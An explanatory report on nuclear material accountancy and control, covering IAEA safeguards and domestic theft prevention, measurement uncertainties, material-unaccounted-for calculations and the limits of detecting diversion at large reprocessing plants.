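# Nuclear material accountancy and control: one set of accounts for preventing theft and verifying States, and its possible use for AI

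## What is nuclear material accountancy and control, and whom does it serve?

Nuclear material accounting and control (NMAC) is the set of measurements, records, inventories and handling rules used to track what plutonium and uranium a nuclear plant has and where it is. Official documents use "accountancy" and "accounting" interchangeably. Plant managers use NMAC to detect theft by staff, and national regulators use it to supervise plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses it to check that a State has not moved material from its civil programme into weapons.

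### Why these materials need an account

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is the lighter isotope uranium-235, which splits readily when neutrons strike it and so can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The product is called low-enriched uranium if that share is below 20% and high-enriched uranium if it is 20% or more. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. It forms inside reactors when a uranium-238 atom absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Any country that generates electricity from uranium therefore also produces plutonium.

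The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* notes that the nuclear material used in some peaceful applications, and the facilities that produce and process it, can also be used to make weapons. Governments keep track of material such as plutonium because they can't tell from the material itself what its owner intends to do with it.

Some materials need closer tracking than others. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "direct use material" as material that could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The category covers high-enriched uranium, nearly all plutonium, and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium. All other nuclear material, including low-enriched uranium, is "indirect use material". The IAEA estimates that a State would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into finished weapon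 components, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Both estimates assume that the State has already built the workshops, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts.

The IAEA also sets a significant quantity (SQ) for each material, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded.

| Material | Significant quantity |
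|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 |

For uranium, the threshold counts only the uranium-235 in the material. Uranium enriched to 90% reaches the threshold at a total weight of about 28 kg, and reactor fuel enriched to 5% reaches it at 1.5 tonnes. The IAEA sets the threshold for natural uranium at 10 tonnes.

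*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) argues that the significant quantity is often wrongly described as the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA's number includes an allowance for the metal that a weapon-maker would lose in processing, and the IAEA itself warns against confusing it with a critical mass. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. Moore suspects that the IAEA keeps the higher number partly because it is short of funds, since he estimates that cutting it to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. That estimate looks rough, because in the IAEA's scheme the frequency of inspections depends mainly on the conversion time, while the significant quantity determines how much material inspectors must be able to notice is missing. A lower figure would still cost more, and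 Moore's underlying worry stands. If less than 8 kg is enough for a weapon, a State could in principle divert enough to make one while staying below the IAEA's threshold.

### Accounting and control

The IAEA defines nuclear material accounting as the activities that establish how much nuclear material is present in a defined area and how that amount changes over a defined period. The defined area is called a material balance area (MBA), and it may be one laboratory, a production line or an entire plant. Its boundary must be drawn where staff can determine the amount of nuclear material in everything that crosses it.

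Control governs who may touch or move the material. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes at Facilities* (2015), a guide for plant operators and regulators, defines control as the activities, devices, systems and procedures that maintain "continuity of knowledge". This means unbroken evidence that material, once measured, still matches its record, both in what it is and where it is.

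For a sealed can of plutonium oxide in a vault, the accounting record holds the can's identity number, the weight of plutonium, the isotopic composition and the shelf. Control consists of the seal on the lid, the rule that two authorised people must be present when anyone opens the vault, and the approval that a worker needs before carrying the can next door. The record describes the can as it was last measured, and controls give confidence that the description is still true. The guards also depend on the record, because without it nobody would know what the vault should contain.

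The IAEA also uses "control" in a looser sense in its safeguards work, where it counts a country's licensing, enforcement and inspection laws as control measures. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, regard this as perhaps the biggest difference between the accounts a State keeps for the IAEA and those a plant keeps to prevent theft. A permit system can satisfy the international requirement while doing little to stop a worker from walking out with a can of nuclear material.

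Nuclear material is harder to account for in some plants than in others. In an item facility, all the material stays in identifiable, intact units. Most power reactors are item facilities. Their fuel arrives as finished assemblies, each with its own number, so an inspector can count them and read the numbers. The count should match the books exactly, and any discrepancy suggests that someone has made a mistake or taken material. A bulk facility handles material in loose form. In a reprocessing plant, for example, workers dissolve spent fuel in acid to separate out the plutonium, which is then held as a solution in tanks and pipes. Workers have to measure the solution because they can't count it. Every measurement carries some error, so a bulk facility's books almost never balance to zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

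Some plants handle both bulk material and separate items. A fuel fabrication plant takes in uranium as gas or powder, presses the powder into small pellets, and ships out numbered fuel assemblies. The IAEA treats the pellets as bulk material because nobody identifies them individually. The plant may have one material balance area for the powder and pellets and another for the finished fuel.

### One record, three sets of readers

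Suppose that a conversion plant sends a drum of low-enriched uranium dioxide powder to a fuel fabrication plant in the same country.

Staff at the receiving plant weigh the drum, take a sample and have a laboratory analyse it. They enter the drum in the general ledger as a domestic receipt, recording the grams of uranium and of uranium-235, the batch identity, the date and the area the drum came from. Their result may differ from the shipper's figure. In an IAEA example that uses round numbers, the shipper declares 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, so the plant records the 5 kg as a shipper/receiver difference. At intervals, staff take a physical inventory by measuring or counting everything present, and compare it with the book inventory, which is the amount calculated from the ledger. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for (MUF).

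The plant's operator sends the record to a national authority, which runs the State system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). This authority compiles the entries from every plant into inventory change reports and sends them to the IAEA in a fixed format. It also makes sure that operators follow the accounting rules, checks their performance where national regulations provide for that, and tests whether measurement error could explain their unaccounted-for material. In Japan, national inspectors have periodic access to almost all the nuclear material in the plants and compare it with the operators' declarations, according to *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017). A regional body can take on the State's role. For example, the European Commission, acting for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), runs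 the system for the European Union.

The national authority can use the same reports for security. The IAEA's 2015 guide lists inventory change reports and material balance reports, along with incident notifications, among the information a regulator can use to judge whether a plant would notice a theft. The security regulator and the safeguards authority may be the same office or separate ones, depending on the country.

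IAEA analysts match the reports of the drum's shipment and receipt, and send States the results twice a year. Inspectors visit the plant, compare the ledger and delivery papers with the State's reports, and weigh or sample some of the material themselves. They too test whether measurement error could explain what is missing. The IAEA then gives the State written statements on what its inspectors did and concluded. The plant's staff produced nearly all the figures, but the government answers for them because the IAEA's agreement is with the government.

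The two uses overlap in the inventory changes that a State reports to the IAEA. One category, "other loss" (code LA), covers both theft and accidents in which material is irretrievably lost. A State therefore records a theft from a plant in its international account.

### Two meanings of "safeguards"

Safeguards are the technical means by which the IAEA verifies that a State is keeping its undertakings, above all that it has not diverted nuclear material. The suspected party is the State itself, or an operator acting for it. Nuclear security, by contrast, is the State's protection of its material and plants against thieves, saboteurs and other non-State actors, including insiders, whose authorised access would let them steal or sabotage.

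Older American usage does not separate the two. In 1974 a draft US government study of plutonium fuel defined safeguards as all measures to detect, deter, prevent or respond to theft, diversion and sabotage. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *Control of Proliferation* that the resulting system had three parts: physical protection (guards, fences, alarms), material control and material accounting. Accounting was slower than the other two, and at the time it was used mainly to confirm, some time afterwards, that the guards and the handling rules had worked, or to help find out how they had failed.

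The same study explained why the international sense differs. Governments that sell nuclear equipment and governments that buy it both want to keep thieves out, but they do not share such an interest when the suspect is the buyer's government. International safeguards therefore assume that the inspector and the inspected State may be adversaries. The IAEA also had no power to provide physical protection, require it, or pursue stolen material.

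States sometimes confuse the two senses. Larsen and colleagues report that some wrongly assume that material under IAEA safeguards must already have accounting good enough for security. In this report, "safeguards" alone means the IAEA's verification, and "domestic safeguards" means the American system for preventing theft.

### How the rules developed

American domestic safeguards came first. The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the country's nuclear programme from 1946 until the mid-1970s, when Congress split its work between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over security and accounting at licensed private plants. Kikuchi quotes an early US government comparison, according to which national and international systems would share many techniques because both are meant to detect diverted material. According to the same comparison, managers inside a country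 would presumably follow national policy, so any diversion there would most likely be small and carried out by one person or a few.

The international obligation comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970. It requires every party that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 1972 the IAEA issued the model for the agreements that implement this requirement as information circular INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires each State to establish and maintain a State system of accounting and control. According to Larsen and colleagues, the IAEA came out of the negotiations holding that control of nuclear material was exclusively the State's responsibility and that monitoring it directly was outside the IAEA's remit.

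The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 States in 2024, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but their scope varies. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, accept safeguards only on specified items. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have voluntarily offered them, and the IAEA selects facilities from a list that each State provides. Much of the accounting in those five countries therefore receives no international review and serves mainly to protect against theft.

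Guidance on security developed separately. Also in 1972, the IAEA published a booklet of recommendations on physical protection, the forerunner of INFCIRC/225. The booklet called physical protection "an essential supplement" to the State's accounting system, treating accounting as primary. The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, in 2011, set out what NMAC should contribute to security at a plant. The recommendations are not binding on States.

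On 28 April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted the binding Resolution 1540, which aims mainly to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors. It requires all States to maintain "appropriate effective measures to account for and secure" the related materials. This requirement applies even to nuclear-armed States and States outside the NPT, which the duty in INFCIRC/153 had not fully covered. But it sets no quantity or deadline, so governments have wide room to decide which measures are effective.

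The IAEA's 2015 guide, Nuclear Security Series No. 25-G (NSS 25-G), gave operators and regulators something more definite. It focuses on insiders and describes an accounting system that can raise an alarm and start a response when material may have gone missing, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment had described an after-the-fact check. According to Kikuchi, the novelty is that NMAC requires quantitative information about the material, which physical protection had never done. He adds that American work on domestic safeguards had covered these design concepts long before. The IAEA then recommended them to everyone in 2015, again without binding force.

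In NSS 25-G, the IAEA asks each national authority to define how much missing material a plant must be able to detect, and how quickly, based on the threats the country faces and the kinds of material the plant holds. The document contains no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold.

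## How does an operator measure, record and balance its nuclear material?

Operators keep their accounts in periods. Each period begins and ends with a physical inventory, with months of receipts, processing and shipments in between. The result of the closing inventory is the opening figure for the next period. The example here is an invented plant that makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. It receives plutonium oxide powder in sealed cans, blends it with uranium oxide, presses the mixture into pellets and ships the pellets in finished fuel rods.

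### Dividing the plant into areas

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, Pillay (1989) advises designers to start from the layout of the process, the places where material changes hands and the measurements that production staff already make. Staff measure whatever crosses an area's boundary at a "key measurement point". The invented plant might have separate areas for the store of unopened cans, the workshop and the finished rods. Only the workshop handles loose material. People there use glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves fixed into the walls, so that they don't breathe in plutonium dust.

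Smaller areas and shorter periods make it easier to work out where and when a discrepancy arose. But *Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman, 2023), a guide from the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, warns that the administrative burden soon becomes prohibitive. American commercial plants that process uranium enriched to less than 5% normally close their balance once a year, give or take 30 days. Their regulator requires one figure for the whole plant, and some operators also calculate a balance for each area for their own use.

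Pillay's manual recommends closing the balance when the hardest material to measure is absent. In the invented plant, that would be between two production runs.

### Receiving material and recording its movements

When a shipment arrives, staff inspect the transport container and its seals, count the cans, read their identity numbers and check the seal on each one. In NSS 25-G, the IAEA recommends that they record the cans in the books immediately using the shipper's figures, then correct the entries after taking their own measurements. Until then, staff keep the cans apart from other stock and do not process them. As an exception, the plant may accept the shipper's value for a finished fuel rod if its casing is intact.

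Two good laboratories rarely agree to the gram, so some shipper/receiver difference is normal. Staff test the difference statistically and compare it with a limit set in advance. If it is too large, they inform the shipper and the national authority, and a third laboratory may analyse a separate sample. Staff need to resolve the difference before opening the cans for production, because nobody can repeat the measurement once the powder has been blended. They also add up the differences over many shipments, because a shipper that always declared slightly too much plutonium could pass every individual test and only the running total would reveal it.

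The receiving plant records the difference as a separate entry in its accounts because, if it kept the shipper's figure, an error in the shipper's laboratory would show up months later as an apparent loss at the plant.

Once the material is inside, staff record every movement. Each entry gives the item or batch number, the old and new locations, the chemical form, the weights with and without the container, the plutonium content, the isotopic composition, and the measurement method with its uncertainty. It also includes the date, the seal number and the signatures of the people who did the work. A second person or a computer check confirms the entry. When a worker empties two cans into a blender, staff close the records for the two items and open one for the new batch. The plant should be able to use these entries to print, at any time, a list of what each area ought to contain.

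### Obtaining the amounts

A scale measures the weight of the whole powder, but even pure plutonium oxide is only about 88% plutonium. To find the amount of plutonium, staff therefore need at least two measurements, the total weight and the fraction that is plutonium, which they multiply together. For uranium they usually need a third, the share of the uranium that is uranium-235.

Solutions are harder to weigh, so a reprocessing plant measures their volume in the tank. Operators bubble gas through tubes in the liquid and measure the pressure needed to push the gas out. That pressure depends on the density of the liquid and its depth above the end of the tube. Staff calculate the density from the difference in pressure between two tubes whose ends are a known vertical distance apart, then use the density and pressure to calculate the liquid's level. They convert the level into a volume with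 a calibration curve, which engineers prepared by filling the tank with known amounts of liquid.

To find the plutonium fraction, staff send a sample of a few grams or millilitres to a laboratory. They stir the solution or mix the powder before sampling so that the sample represents the whole batch. Chemists can measure the plutonium in several ways. In gravimetry, they heat the sample until it becomes an oxide of known composition, then weigh it. In titration, they add a reagent until a chemical reaction is complete, and calculate the plutonium from the amount of reagent used. In isotope dilution, they add a known quantity of a tracer isotope that the sample hardly contains, such as plutonium-244. A mass spectrometer, which separates charged atoms by their mass, then measures the ratio of the sample's plutonium atoms to tracer atoms. If the ratio is three to one, the sample held about three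 times as much plutonium as the chemists added. The mass spectrometer also measures the isotopic composition.

Laboratory analysis uses up the sample and takes time. Staff can measure a closed container without opening it by non-destructive assay, which relies on the radiation or heat that the material gives off:

- **Gamma rays.** Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector held against a container of uranium can measure the uranium-235 line at 186 kiloelectronvolts, and its strength indicates the enrichment. The same technique gives the isotopic composition of plutonium.
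- **Neutrons.** Some plutonium isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. A coincidence counter registers neutrons that arrive almost together, and so separates these fissions from stray neutrons. Uranium emits too few neutrons of its own, so staff place a neutron source beside it to make some of its atoms split.
- **Heat.** Radioactive decay keeps plutonium warm. A calorimeter measures the heat in watts, and staff divide the result by the watts that each gram should produce.

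The heat and neutron methods for plutonium both require its isotopic composition, because the isotopes differ widely in how much heat they produce and how often they split. Staff commonly get the composition from a gamma measurement, and any error in it carries over into the calculated mass.

### How accurate the measurements are

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve in normal working conditions. Most of the values are based on a database of measurements that operators and inspectors made of the same material, collected over more than 30 years. Where the database holds too few results, specialists supply provisional estimates. The values are goals for laboratories and have no regulatory force.

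Each figure in the table is one standard deviation, as a percentage of the amount measured. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about one result in three will be wrong by more than that figure.

| Measurement | Random error (%) | Systematic error (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight up to 20 kg, electronic balance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Volume in a main accounting tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
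| Volume in a main accounting tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Sampling of plutonium oxide | 0.1 | not yet defined | – |
| Sampling of dirty MOX scrap | 10 | not yet defined | – |
| Plutonium in pure oxide, gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plutonium in dissolved spent fuel, isotope dilution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Uranium-235 to uranium-238 ratio, low-enriched uranium, mass spectrometry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
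| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium oxide through thin steel, gamma rays | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Plutonium in a can of oxide, neutrons | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, neutrons | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a can of pure plutonium oxide holding 2 kg of plutonium, weighing, sampling and gravimetry together give an uncertainty of about 0.13%, or 2.5 g. The neutron counter's uncertainty on the same can is 22 g. For a tank of dissolved spent fuel in a new plant, the volume, density, sampling and isotope-dilution errors combine to about 0.5%, and sampling contributes most.

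Laboratory analysis loses its accuracy advantage for dirty scrap, which is rejected material that contains a lot of impurities. Plutonium is spread so unevenly through the scrap that a result from a small sample may be wrong by 10%, however good the chemical analysis is. The target error for an advanced neutron counter, which measures the whole container, is 5.1%.

Faster measurements can also be less certain. One X-ray instrument can measure the plutonium in dissolved spent fuel in 50 minutes to two and a half hours, but its uncertainty is 0.94%, compared with 0.28% for isotope dilution. The IAEA includes calorimetry, which measures heat, in its list of methods but gives no target for it.

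### Calibration, standards and the two kinds of error

Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so high and low results partly cancel. Systematic error pushes a whole series of measurements in the same direction, for example because staff calibrated an instrument against a standard whose stated value was slightly wrong.

Suppose the invented plant receives 400 kg of plutonium in 200 cans of 2 kg each, and analyses each can with a random error of 0.2% and a systematic error of 0.2%. Each error is 4 g per can. Over 200 cans, the total random error grows only with the square root of the number of cans, to about 57 g, while the systematic errors add up to 800 g. Repeating the measurements in the same way would not reduce the 800 g.

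This is why the IAEA lists the two errors separately. When specialists met in 2010 to revise the targets, some questioned the split because laboratories by then usually stated a single total uncertainty. The analysts who evaluate material balances replied that they needed both numbers to calculate the uncertainty of a sum. The IAEA kept the two columns and added a third for the total.

A systematic error can also cancel if it affects both sides of the account. Coleman's formula for the uncertainty of a balance subtracts the systematic effect on material leaving the plant from the effect on material entering it. If one method reads 0.2% high on both 400 kg of receipts and 395 kg of shipments, the two errors are 0.80 kg and 0.79 kg, and the balance is off by only 10 g. The cancellation fails when the plant measures incoming powder by one method and finished fuel by another.

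Operators limit both errors with a measurement control programme. Staff calibrate each instrument with standards, which are objects or samples whose certified values trace back to a national or international reference. Between calibrations they regularly measure a standard, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real measurements, and plot the results on a chart with a warning limit and an outer limit. If a result falls beyond the outer limit, they recalibrate, re-measure and review whether earlier results are still valid. Repeated measurements of the same item show the size of the random error. Splitting a sample among several laboratories can reveal a bias that one laboratory would not notice alone. NSS 25-G recommends that the accounting department oversee the programme independently of production staff, so that production staff do not check their own figures.

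### Stopping, cleaning out and counting

At the end of the period, managers halt all movements so that staff count every item exactly once. Workers run the process lines empty, clean out the glove boxes and put the loose powder into containers, which staff weigh, sample or assay. Some plants can't stop completely. They take an inventory while material is still in process, so they have to measure or estimate what is inside the equipment at a fixed moment.

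Much of the stock will already be in cans that staff measured and sealed earlier. The counters read the number on each can, check that the seal is intact and confirm the location. They may also take a quick neutron or gamma measurement of some of the cans. Coloured stickers show which items they have already counted. They also check containers marked "empty", and any other material in the plant that someone could pass off as plutonium. The IAEA recommends that the counters be people who are not responsible for the material, and that nobody count alone.

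Staff then compare the physical list with the books item by item, which catches cans on the wrong shelf and transposed digits. They must investigate each discrepancy before correcting the books. A missing can needs immediate attention, whatever the plant's total turns out to be.

### Calculating the material unaccounted for

The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives the standard equation in DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a short reference page:

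MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases, such as receipts.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments and measured waste.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period.

The part in brackets is the book inventory. Suppose the workshop in the invented plant began the year with 120.0 kg of plutonium, received 400.0 kg and sent out 395.0 kg. The book inventory is 120.0 + 400.0 − 395.0 = 125.0 kg. Staff find 123.2 kg, so the MUF is 125.0 − 123.2 = 1.8 kg.

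A positive MUF is an apparent loss of material, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this quantity the "inventory difference", which is arguably a better name because a MUF of 1.8 kg doesn't mean that 1.8 kg has left the facility.

The operator reports the result to the national authority, in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium and in kilograms for natural and depleted uranium. It also adjusts the books to match what staff found. The next period therefore begins at 123.2 kg, and the 1.8 kg remains on record as the MUF for the closed period.

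In an item facility, such as the store of sealed cans, the MUF should be zero, because staff count the items instead of measuring the material. Radioactive decay slowly reduces the plutonium in a store, and a power reactor both consumes and creates nuclear material. But staff can calculate these changes and enter them in the books, so they don't produce a MUF.

A bulk facility has some MUF in almost every period because of measurement error. Coleman notes that the expected value is still zero in a system that works properly, so the MUFs from many periods should add up to roughly zero. A series that stays positive suggests a continuing loss or a bias in the measurements, even if each figure is unremarkable by itself. The operator can use statistical tests to judge whether measurement error plausibly explains a figure such as 1.8 kg. Exact zeros year after year would be a bad sign in a workshop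 that handles powder, because real measurements contain some error.

### Hold-up, scrap and waste

Besides measurement error, MUF can come from material left in the equipment, which accountants call hold-up. Powder settles in ducts, filters and the corners of glove boxes, and solutions leave deposits in pipes. This material is still in the plant, but staff may be unable to reach it, and measuring it from outside through steel walls gives uncertain results. The IAEA's 2022 targets list gamma measurements of hold-up in process equipment and ventilation systems but give no values for them, so operators lack an agreed benchmark for one of their hardest measurements.

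Unmeasured hold-up does not affect the balance if the amount stays constant. If 3 kg sits in the ducts throughout the year, it is missing from both PB and PE, and the two omissions cancel. But if the deposit grows from 3 kg to 4 kg, staff will find 1 kg less than the books show, which would explain more than half of the invented plant's 1.8 kg. If they clean the ducts thoroughly the following year and recover that extra kilogram, the next MUF will be 1 kg lower. Irregular cleaning can therefore produce alternating apparent losses and gains in a plant where nothing has gone missing. Pillay's manual recommends cleaning on a consistent schedule and measuring what comes out, so that engineers can model how much the equipment normally retains.

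A small amount of scrap can add a lot of uncertainty to the balance. Suppose 2 kg of the 123.2 kg in the closing inventory is a single lot of dirty scrap, which staff have measured by sampling with an error of 10%, or 0.2 kg. If the other 121.2 kg were all well-measured oxide, its uncertainty would be about 0.15 kg, even in the worst case where every can had the same error. NSS 25-G recommends recycling scrap more often, so that less of it is on hand when staff take the inventory. Where that isn't possible, staff can keep the scrap from each shift or process unit separate and measure it promptly.

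Waste leaves the area as part of Y. A drum of contaminated gloves and wipes may hold only a few grams of plutonium, so an error of 11% on one drum hardly matters. But for 500 drums with 10 g in each, the systematic error of 5% alone amounts to 250 g.

### Why a figure obtained by subtraction spoils the balance

Waste is hard to measure, so an operator might be tempted to calculate it instead. Suppose the 395.0 kg in the example covers only shipments of finished fuel, and nobody has measured the waste. The accountant notices that 1.8 kg is missing, assumes it went into the waste drums and enters 1.8 kg of waste. Y rises to 396.8 kg, the book inventory falls to 123.2 kg, and the MUF becomes zero.

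The material balance would have been zero whatever had happened. If the accountant sets the waste entry, W, equal to PB + X − Y − PE and then subtracts it from the book inventory, every term cancels. Had a worker stolen the 1.8 kg, the accountant would have made the same entry and still got zero, so the balance can't be used to tell whether anything is missing. Soviet plants kept accounts by this kind of subtraction.

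Sources differ on when staff may estimate material by subtraction. Pillay's manual includes a "by-difference method" for material that nobody can reach, in which staff subtract what came out of the process from what went in. NSS 25-G is stricter: it allows estimates of unmeasured hold-up and losses if they come from earlier engineering studies, but forbids deriving them from the balance that staff are trying to close. The stricter rule is right for calculating MUF. An estimate from last year's tests may be poor, but it doesn't depend on what has gone missing this year, so a theft or an error can still show up as a difference.

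## How large a loss can a material balance detect?

The workshop in the invented plant ended its year with a MUF of 1.8 kg. Whether that should worry anyone depends on how it compares with sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error would give the MUF if nothing were missing.

### From measurement errors to sigma MUF

Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a US government laboratory's accounting software, gives the usual model of a measurement:

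measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error and s is the systematic error, which stays the same until staff recalibrate the instrument. Each follows a bell curve centred on zero.

The MUF combines four measured totals. If their errors are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. This holds even for the terms that staff subtract, because subtracting an uncertain number makes a result less certain, just as adding one does:

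σ²(MUF) = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

Suppose that the workshop knows its total receipts and shipments for the year to within 0.3%, and each inventory to within 0.5%.

| Term | Amount (kg) | Error (%) | Standard deviation (kg) | Variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory, PB | 120.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Receipts, X | 400.0 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Shipments, Y | 395.0 | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.40 |
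| Closing inventory, PE | 123.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The variances add up to 3.58 kg², which gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 kg. Receipts and shipments account for about four fifths of the variance, so a better scale for the closing inventory would barely reduce it.

The errors are rarely quite independent. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* includes a correction for this in the two inventories. Their systematic errors largely cancel if staff measure both inventories with the same instrument and do not recalibrate it in between, and those on receipts and shipments can cancel in the same way. If the whole 0.5% were systematic, sigma MUF in the workshop would fall to 1.7 kg. The correction matters much more in a plant with a large stock and a small flow.

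Sigma MUF covers only measurement error. In its statistical manual, the IAEA (1982) distinguishes an error, the difference between the measured and true values, from a mistake, such as a wrongly copied number, and notes that the usual inferences assume data without mistakes. Sigma MUF also excludes unmeasured growth in hold-up and figures that an operator has falsified.

The error percentages are estimates too. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, point out that instruments in plants often perform worse than an analysis of their known error sources predicts. They call the unexplained error "dark uncertainty". If the true sigma MUF in the workshop were 2.8 kg instead of 1.9 kg, an alarm threshold set to give one false alarm in 20 balances would give about one in seven.

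### Setting the alarm

An accountant tests the balance by choosing a threshold and investigating any MUF above it. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the MUF exceeds the threshold when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the chance that it does so when a given amount is missing. A loss moves the centre of the bell curve from zero to the amount lost without changing its width.

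In a one-sided test, which looks only for losses, a false-alarm probability of 5% puts the threshold at 1.65 times sigma MUF, or about 3.1 kg in the workshop. The MUF of 1.8 kg is below this threshold, and measurement error alone would produce a MUF of 1.8 kg or more in about one year in six.

If someone had taken 8 kg, the MUF would exceed the 3.1 kg alarm threshold more than 99% of the time. A loss of 4 kg would trigger the alarm about two times in three, and a loss of 2 kg a little more than one time in four. The workshop therefore reliably detects a loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, but is much less reliable at detecting a loss of 4 kg, the quantity that the US Department of Energy uses.

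A balance below the threshold doesn't prove that no material is missing. If 4 kg were missing, measurement error would still bring the MUF down to 1.8 kg or less about one time in eight. With 8 kg missing, that would happen about one time in 2,000.

A material balance can detect a loss with 95% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, if the loss is at least 3.3 times sigma MUF. The alarm threshold is 1.65 sigma above zero, and the loss must shift the centre of the curve another 1.65 sigma above the threshold. In the workshop, the smallest such loss is 6.2 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium at these rates, a plant needs a sigma MUF of 2.4 kg or less.

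The accountant could catch smaller losses by lowering the alarm threshold. A threshold of 0.9 kg would detect a 4 kg loss with 95% probability, but the alarm would also go off in about one in three years when nothing was missing. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% with fewer than 5% false alarms. False alarms interrupt production, and past experience suggests that operators who get too many start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

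Because the threshold is a multiple of sigma MUF, a plant with poor measurements gets a more lenient test. Sandia National Laboratories notes that regulators often address this by limiting sigma MUF itself.

### The same test in a large plant

Measurement errors are roughly a fixed percentage of the material, so sigma MUF grows with the amount a plant handles, but the significant quantity stays at 8 kg.

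A reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year with an uncertainty of 1% of that throughput has a sigma MUF of 80 kg. Its alarm threshold is about 132 kg, and the smallest loss it can detect with 95% probability is about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The annual balance is close to useless for detecting a loss of 8 kg, because the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody had removed anything.

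To bring sigma MUF down to 2.4 kg, the plant would have to close its material balance to within 0.03% of its annual throughput of 8,000 kg. The IAEA expects that accuracy from an electronic scale weighing a single container. Isotope dilution is the best method available for measuring the plutonium content of dissolved spent fuel, and the IAEA expects it to have a systematic error of 0.2%. If that error lasts all year, it alone amounts to 16 kg.

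Smaller plants have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year (800 kg for plutonium) with a sigma MUF of 0.5% of throughput, or 4 kg. Its material balance would detect the loss of one significant quantity spread over a year about 64% of the time, well short of the 95% goal.

Engineers knew about the problem before any plant of this size was running under IAEA safeguards. In the late 1970s the United States built a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, designed to process five tonnes of spent fuel a day for 200 to 250 days a year. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, that throughput and the measurement methods of the time made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet.

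### Miller's argument and Lyman's reassessment

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the argument public in 1990, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaigning group in Washington. The IAEA's goal was to detect an abrupt diversion of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, and this was still the goal when later authors reviewed it. Miller applied the arithmetic above to Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho, which would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With an uncertainty of 1%, he put the detectable loss at 246 kg. This is less than the 264 kg above because he used a lower throughput, which his figure implies was about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year.

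He also argued that the goal should count as a performance standard, so failing to meet it mattered. Without such a standard, he said, the international system would lose credibility, and governments would have less reason to make their national accounts strict enough to deter thieves. The second reason links the two uses of accounting, since the balance misses the same losses whether a government or an employee removes the material.

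Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reexamined Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) to see whether 15 years of technical work had answered it. He published a revised version as a chapter of Sokolski's *Falling Behind* (2008), a collection on the limits of IAEA inspections.

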